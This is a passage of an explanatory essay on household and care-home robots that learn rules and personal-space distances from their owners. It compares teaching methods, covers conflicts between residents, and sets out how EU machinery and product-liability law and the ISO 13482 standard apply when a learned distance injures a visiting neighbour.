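| Border drawn with a laser pointer (Sprute and colleagues) | About 6 to 10 centimetres off around a carpet; wrong seed point in 9% of runs | One drawing per area | None |
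| Drawn rules revised by choices (Wilde and colleagues) | Exact areas, but limits can become prices in seconds | 10 to 38 rules, then up to 20 choices | Direction and speed in certain areas |
| Sentences turned into map rules (Chae and colleagues) | 71% to 95% of test commands converted exactly | One sentence per rule, once the areas have names | Times, alarms, low battery and people nearby |
| Remarks extended to new tasks (Patel and Chernova) | Right response for 71% of new tasks | 40 answers, ideally with reasons | Eight conditions, such as whether the user is asleep |
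| Remarks turned into navigation weights (Sethuraman and colleagues) | More or less distance or speed, with no fixed minimum | One remark per preference | Room, lighting, objects and people |

Combining drawn and spoken rules seems best for a home. The owner could draw the bedroom on the map once, name it and later say, "Stay out of the bedroom after ten." The drawing would mark the place more precisely than a sentence could, and the sentence would add when the rule applies. The robot could use remarks about comfort to adjust its behaviour outside the forbidden areas, where a misunderstanding is less serious.

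### When residents want different things

People disagree about house rules even when they consider the same tasks. The five older adults whom Patel and Chernova interviewed had an average agreement score of 0.23, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This disagreement is a good reason to train a separate program for each person, but separate programs don't help when a grandmother and her grandson share one robot.

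Sethuraman and colleagues' method deletes an old rule when a new remark contradicts it. This is sensible if one person has changed their mind. However, the stored rule includes the room, the lighting, the objects and whether people are present, but not who stated it. A grandson could therefore erase his grandmother's request for more distance by telling the robot to hurry up. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the system should ask about such conflicts instead of resolving them on its own.

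Recent language models also do poorly at this. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a resident with a cold has asked for no air conditioning in the living room, and another now asks the robot to turn it on. The robot passes if it explains the conflict and suggests an alternative, such as cooling the second person's room, but fails if it simply obeys the latest request. The six recent models passed only 62% to 77% of the episodes in a set about dealing with several people, which also covered things like keeping secrets. Each model did worse on this set than on any other.

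These residents were simulated, and real ones might be less willing to compromise. A robot could at least store each rule with the name of the person who stated it, and follow the stricter rule until the residents agree. This would protect the grandmother and inconvenience her grandson only slightly when the rules are about distance, but when they are about access to the kitchen, any one resident could deprive all the others of the robot's help with cooking.

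## Who answers for limits an owner has taught: standards and law

Even if a robot always follows the strictest resident, other people have chosen the distance it keeps from visitors. Suppose a family buys a robot that stays one metre away from people. It drives at one metre per second and needs half a metre to stop, so it starts braking 1.5 metres from anyone in its path. In a narrow hallway, it stops constantly. The family praises it whenever it comes closer and gets past, and after a few months it stays only 30 centimetres away.

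Then a neighbour visits and walks towards the robot at one metre per second. It starts braking when she is 80 centimetres away. Less than half a second later it hits her at just over half its original speed, and she falls and breaks her wrist. If it had started braking at the distance it kept when it was new, it would have stopped just as she reached it.

European Union law is useful for examining who is responsible for this injury because two new laws expressly cover products that keep learning. One governs what a company may sell, and the other governs when it must pay compensation. As of early December 2026, both are due to start applying to new robots within days or weeks.

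### What an owner may change

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, lists the safety requirements that a machine must meet before a company can sell it in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but a later correction changed the date, as a table by IBF Solutions shows. Machines that reach the market earlier come under a directive from 2006.

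The requirement closest to taught limits concerns the control system. In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must set the limits of the machine's safety functions, which protect people from risks. The control system must then prevent the machine or an operator from making any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation. This expressly includes changes during the learning phase. An operator is anyone who operates or adjusts a machine, including a family that adjusts its robot's behaviour through praise.

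Owners may still teach the robot under this rule. The family may teach it to stay off a rug or two metres away, and may even teach it to come closer if it still can't hurt anyone. But a warning in the manual against praising close passes would not satisfy the rule, because the control system has to prevent the hazard. Manufacturers must first design hazards out, then add protective devices, and use warnings only for the risks that remain.

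The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee arising as the machine's behaviour evolves. A company selling a robot that learns from praise can foresee that people will praise it for being quick.

Other requirements affect the teaching methods themselves:

| Situation | Requirement | Consequence for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A family teaches the robot by stopping it | Emergency stops back up other safeguards and do not replace them | The robot must avoid people even if nobody presses the button |
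| A person supervises the robot, ready to take over | The design should avoid monitoring that requires long concentration | Long supervised training at home is hard to justify |
| The robot has practised only with adults | Outside an enclosed zone, it must detect any person or domestic animal it could endanger | Children and pets count, even if the training data left them out |
| People find the robot's closeness stressful | Protection from contact must also take account of psychological stress | Avoiding collisions is not enough |

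If an objective set by these requirements cannot be met with the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A company might argue, for example, that no available detector recognises every toddler in every position.

### Which robots the regulation covers

The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner with wifi is therefore outside it. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so a humanoid that cleans, fetches things and opens the door may be outside it too. The regulation lists consumers among the people it protects, which might favour covering the humanoid, but it also covers portable chainsaws, and those would explain the mention of consumers even if humanoids were excluded.

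The exclusion doesn't apply to robots built for hotels and care homes, because they are not intended for domestic use. The distance a robot has been taught to keep could therefore break a detailed rule in a care home but not in a private flat. In practice, a company that sells one model to both markets would have to meet the stricter requirements.

For most machines, the manufacturer checks compliance itself, but it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The assessor can examine a sample machine of that model, the company's whole quality system or each individual machine. If the learned system is built into the robot, the outside assessment covers only that system.

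A company needs an assessor for a taught distance if that distance is all that keeps the robot from hitting people, because it then serves a safety function. If a fixed program enforces a calculated minimum and the robot learns only how much extra room people like, the company can argue that the learned part affects comfort alone. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to keep the two distances separate.

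The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that continue to learn after deployment or also those that finish learning beforehand. A robot that learns from praise at home qualifies under both readings. A filter like AnySafe is harder to classify because its networks stop learning before use, but the owner can still change the limit by supplying a new picture.

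### The amendment of July 2026

The EU's AI Act was also going to impose requirements on AI safety systems in machinery. In July 2026, an EU law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly and required the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from 20 January 2027.

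IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Agustin Reyna, head of the consumer organisation BEUC, said the deal "creates dangerous loopholes and confusion" for businesses and consumers. It also reports that the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change for machinery but regretted that makers of medical devices would still face overlapping rules.

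Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring self-evolving machines to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. But if the brake's software stopped learning before it left the factory, it may not count as self-evolving.

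The delay matters less for the neighbour's injury than the critics suggest. The rule against hazardous changes during learning is already in the regulation and takes effect in January. The AI Act's requirements for safety systems in other products also start only in August 2028. The later additions include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which could reveal that many families are teaching their robots the same dangerous habit, a pattern no single family would notice.

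### What the standards add

Technical standards give engineers more detailed guidance than a legal requirement to prevent hazardous situations, which doesn't specify how many centimetres of clearance to leave. Standards are generally voluntary, but if the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

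ISO 13482 is the main standard for home robots. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, which include mobile servants, physical assistants that support a person's movements, and machines that carry people. It sets requirements for inherently safe design, protective measures and information for users. The Machinery Regulation prioritises these in the same order.

A revision will extend the standard to service robots in personal and commercial use, but not to industrial or medical robots. According to iTeh's *ISO/FDIS 13482*, the draft entered the approval phase in July 2025. In mid-2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft in that phase. DIN's *ISO/FDIS 13482* (2025) also lists a European version of the draft.

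The revised standard bases safety requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch. That suits a home better than a rule about distance alone, because a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them. Safety then depends on the force and speed of the contact.

The draft's abstract defines the robots by their use, so a humanoid that works in a home counts as a service robot. But a robot on two legs is harder to stop safely than one on wheels. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a normal stop ends by cutting power to the motors, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. Without power, a wheeled robot stands still, but a humanoid may fall onto the person it stopped for. The regulation also allows an operational stop that leaves the power on, if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. A humanoid would probably need to stop this way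 near people.

Sárosi (2025) says in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* that standards for humanoids are behind the technology. Most of the 121 studies he reviews, from 2021 to 2025, deal with physical safety. Fewer address standards or the social questions that arise when several people share a robot.

### The neighbour's claim

The neighbour would claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive sets common rules for when companies must compensate people for damage caused by defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same day to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). If the family's robot reached the market earlier, older rules apply.

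She would have to show that the robot was defective. The original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, calls a product defective if it lacks "the safety which the public at large is entitled to expect". The relevant circumstances include reasonably foreseeable use and misuse, and the effect of any ability to keep learning. An overview of the directive, *eu product liability directive 101 chart*, also lists the ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale.

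This weakens the company's most obvious defence, that the robot kept a safe distance when it left the factory. If the robot's ability to learn made it dangerous, it already had that ability when the family bought it. The family's preference for the shorter distance does not help the company much either, because the neighbour never agreed to it. The company would have a better defence if the robot had a fixed minimum and the family had removed it with unofficial software, though a court might still ask whether the company should have foreseen this.

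The directive concerns companies, so a claim against the family would rest on national law. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer's duties can pass to someone who makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. Praising the robot through a built-in function is not such a change, so the family doesn't take on those duties.

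Even a family that rewrote the robot's software would not become a manufacturer, because the regulation exempts non-professional users who modify their own machine for their own use. The exemption does not cover a care home, which could become legally responsible as the manufacturer if its technician disabled the minimum distance and the robot then needed new protective devices and changes to its safety controls.

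| Question | What the texts settle | What they leave to courts or national law |
|---|---|---|
| Should the robot have allowed 30 centimetres? | Not if the Machinery Regulation covers it and the change could lead to a hazard | Whether it is a household appliance, and what visitors' behaviour the company had to expect |
| Can the company blame what the robot learned? | Continued learning counts when judging whether the robot is defective | How safe people may expect a robot that adapts to its owner to be |
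| Was the neighbour partly responsible? | If so, the company may owe less or nothing | Whether it was careless to walk towards the robot |
| Must the family pay? | Using the teaching function does not make it the manufacturer | Whether it was careless to shorten the distance or not to warn her |
| Can records show what happened? | A covered robot that keeps learning stores data on its safety decisions for a year | How she can obtain the data, which the regulation reserves for authorities |

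Her claim could also be too late. According to the same overview, liability expires ten years after the product or a modified version of it reaches the market, or after 25 years in exceptional cases. If the robot is eleven years old but learned the shorter distance last month, a court might have to decide whether that learning made it a modified product.

### Who should decide how close is too close

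An owner who lives with a robot knows things that its manufacturer can't. The older adults interviewed about household tasks rarely agreed on what a robot should do, so the same rules would not suit all of them. A woman who can't lift her arms may need a robot to hold a cup to her lips, and a minimum distance designed for strangers would prevent that. This is the best argument for letting owners adapt their robots freely. EU law goes a small way towards this by exempting people who modify their own machines from the manufacturer's duties.

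The argument is much weaker when somebody else bears the risk. In the hallway case, the neighbour broke a wrist while the family benefited from faster deliveries. Owners can also misjudge dangers to themselves. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where humanoids work, and opens with a request for a bath, "nice and toasty". A resident with little feeling in her feet might approve of water that scalds her, and a robot that learns from her approval would then run the next bath just as hot.

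Manufacturers can limit both kinds of mistake by setting minimum restrictions that owners may tighten but not loosen. The main argument for this is that a robot that keeps too much distance only delivers the tea late, while one that keeps too little can injure somebody. The manufacturer also knows how quickly the robot brakes, which a family can't learn from uneventful trips.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes close to this position, since it blocks only changes that could lead to a hazard. Ståhl and Romani defend the related principle that those who design, manufacture and deploy a technology, not workers, are responsible for the new risks it brings to a workplace. In a care home, those who deploy the robot would include the company running the home. The principle is harder to apply in a private home, where the person who deploys the robot may also be the one it injures.

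A single minimum distance would be crude. A robot that has slowed to 20 centimetres per second can start braking 22 centimetres from someone walking towards it at one metre per second and still stop before they touch. A minimum distance that depends on speed would therefore allow a robot to approach people slowly, and a separate limit on force would cover contact that somebody wants, such as help with drinking.

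Tightening a limit isn't always safe. If a family forbids the robot to come within three metres of the grandmother, it can't bring her a telephone after a fall. The regulation's test, whether a change could lead to a hazard, handles this better than a rule that allows any tightening.

Even a sensible floor leaves the decision to a company and its customer. Visitors, children and many care residents neither choose the robot nor teach it, and some can't step aside. The company has a reason to set the floor as low as it can, because customers will complain about a robot that keeps stopping. BEUC's criticism of the July amendment shares part of this concern, but for consumers in general rather than visitors.

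Care residents are also exposed to robots all day and can't go home to get away from them. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day, though most of those may be harmless.

The Machinery Regulation protects anyone in a machine's danger zone, whether or not they agreed to be there. But when it requires a learning robot to explain what it is about to do, the explanation is for operators. The neighbour was not an operator and had no obvious way to ask for the original distance.

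The robot could use the shorter distance only with the people who taught it, and the factory distance with everyone else. It would have to tell people apart, perhaps by their faces, and some visitors would dislike that more than having the robot come close. A simpler rule would be to return to the factory distance whenever more people are in the home than live there. This would have protected the neighbour if the robot had counted her before it met her in the hallway.

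Protection for bystanders can also go too far. If any guest could veto the robot's behaviour, a guest could stop a robot that a disabled owner needs in order to eat. It seems fairer to let guests increase the distance the robot keeps from them, but not change what it does for anyone else. Care home residents should have at least the same power, because they live with the robot. If a resident with dementia can't state a preference, the robot should keep at least the factory-set distance unless her care requires it to come closer, even if staff have taught it a quicker route closer to her chair.
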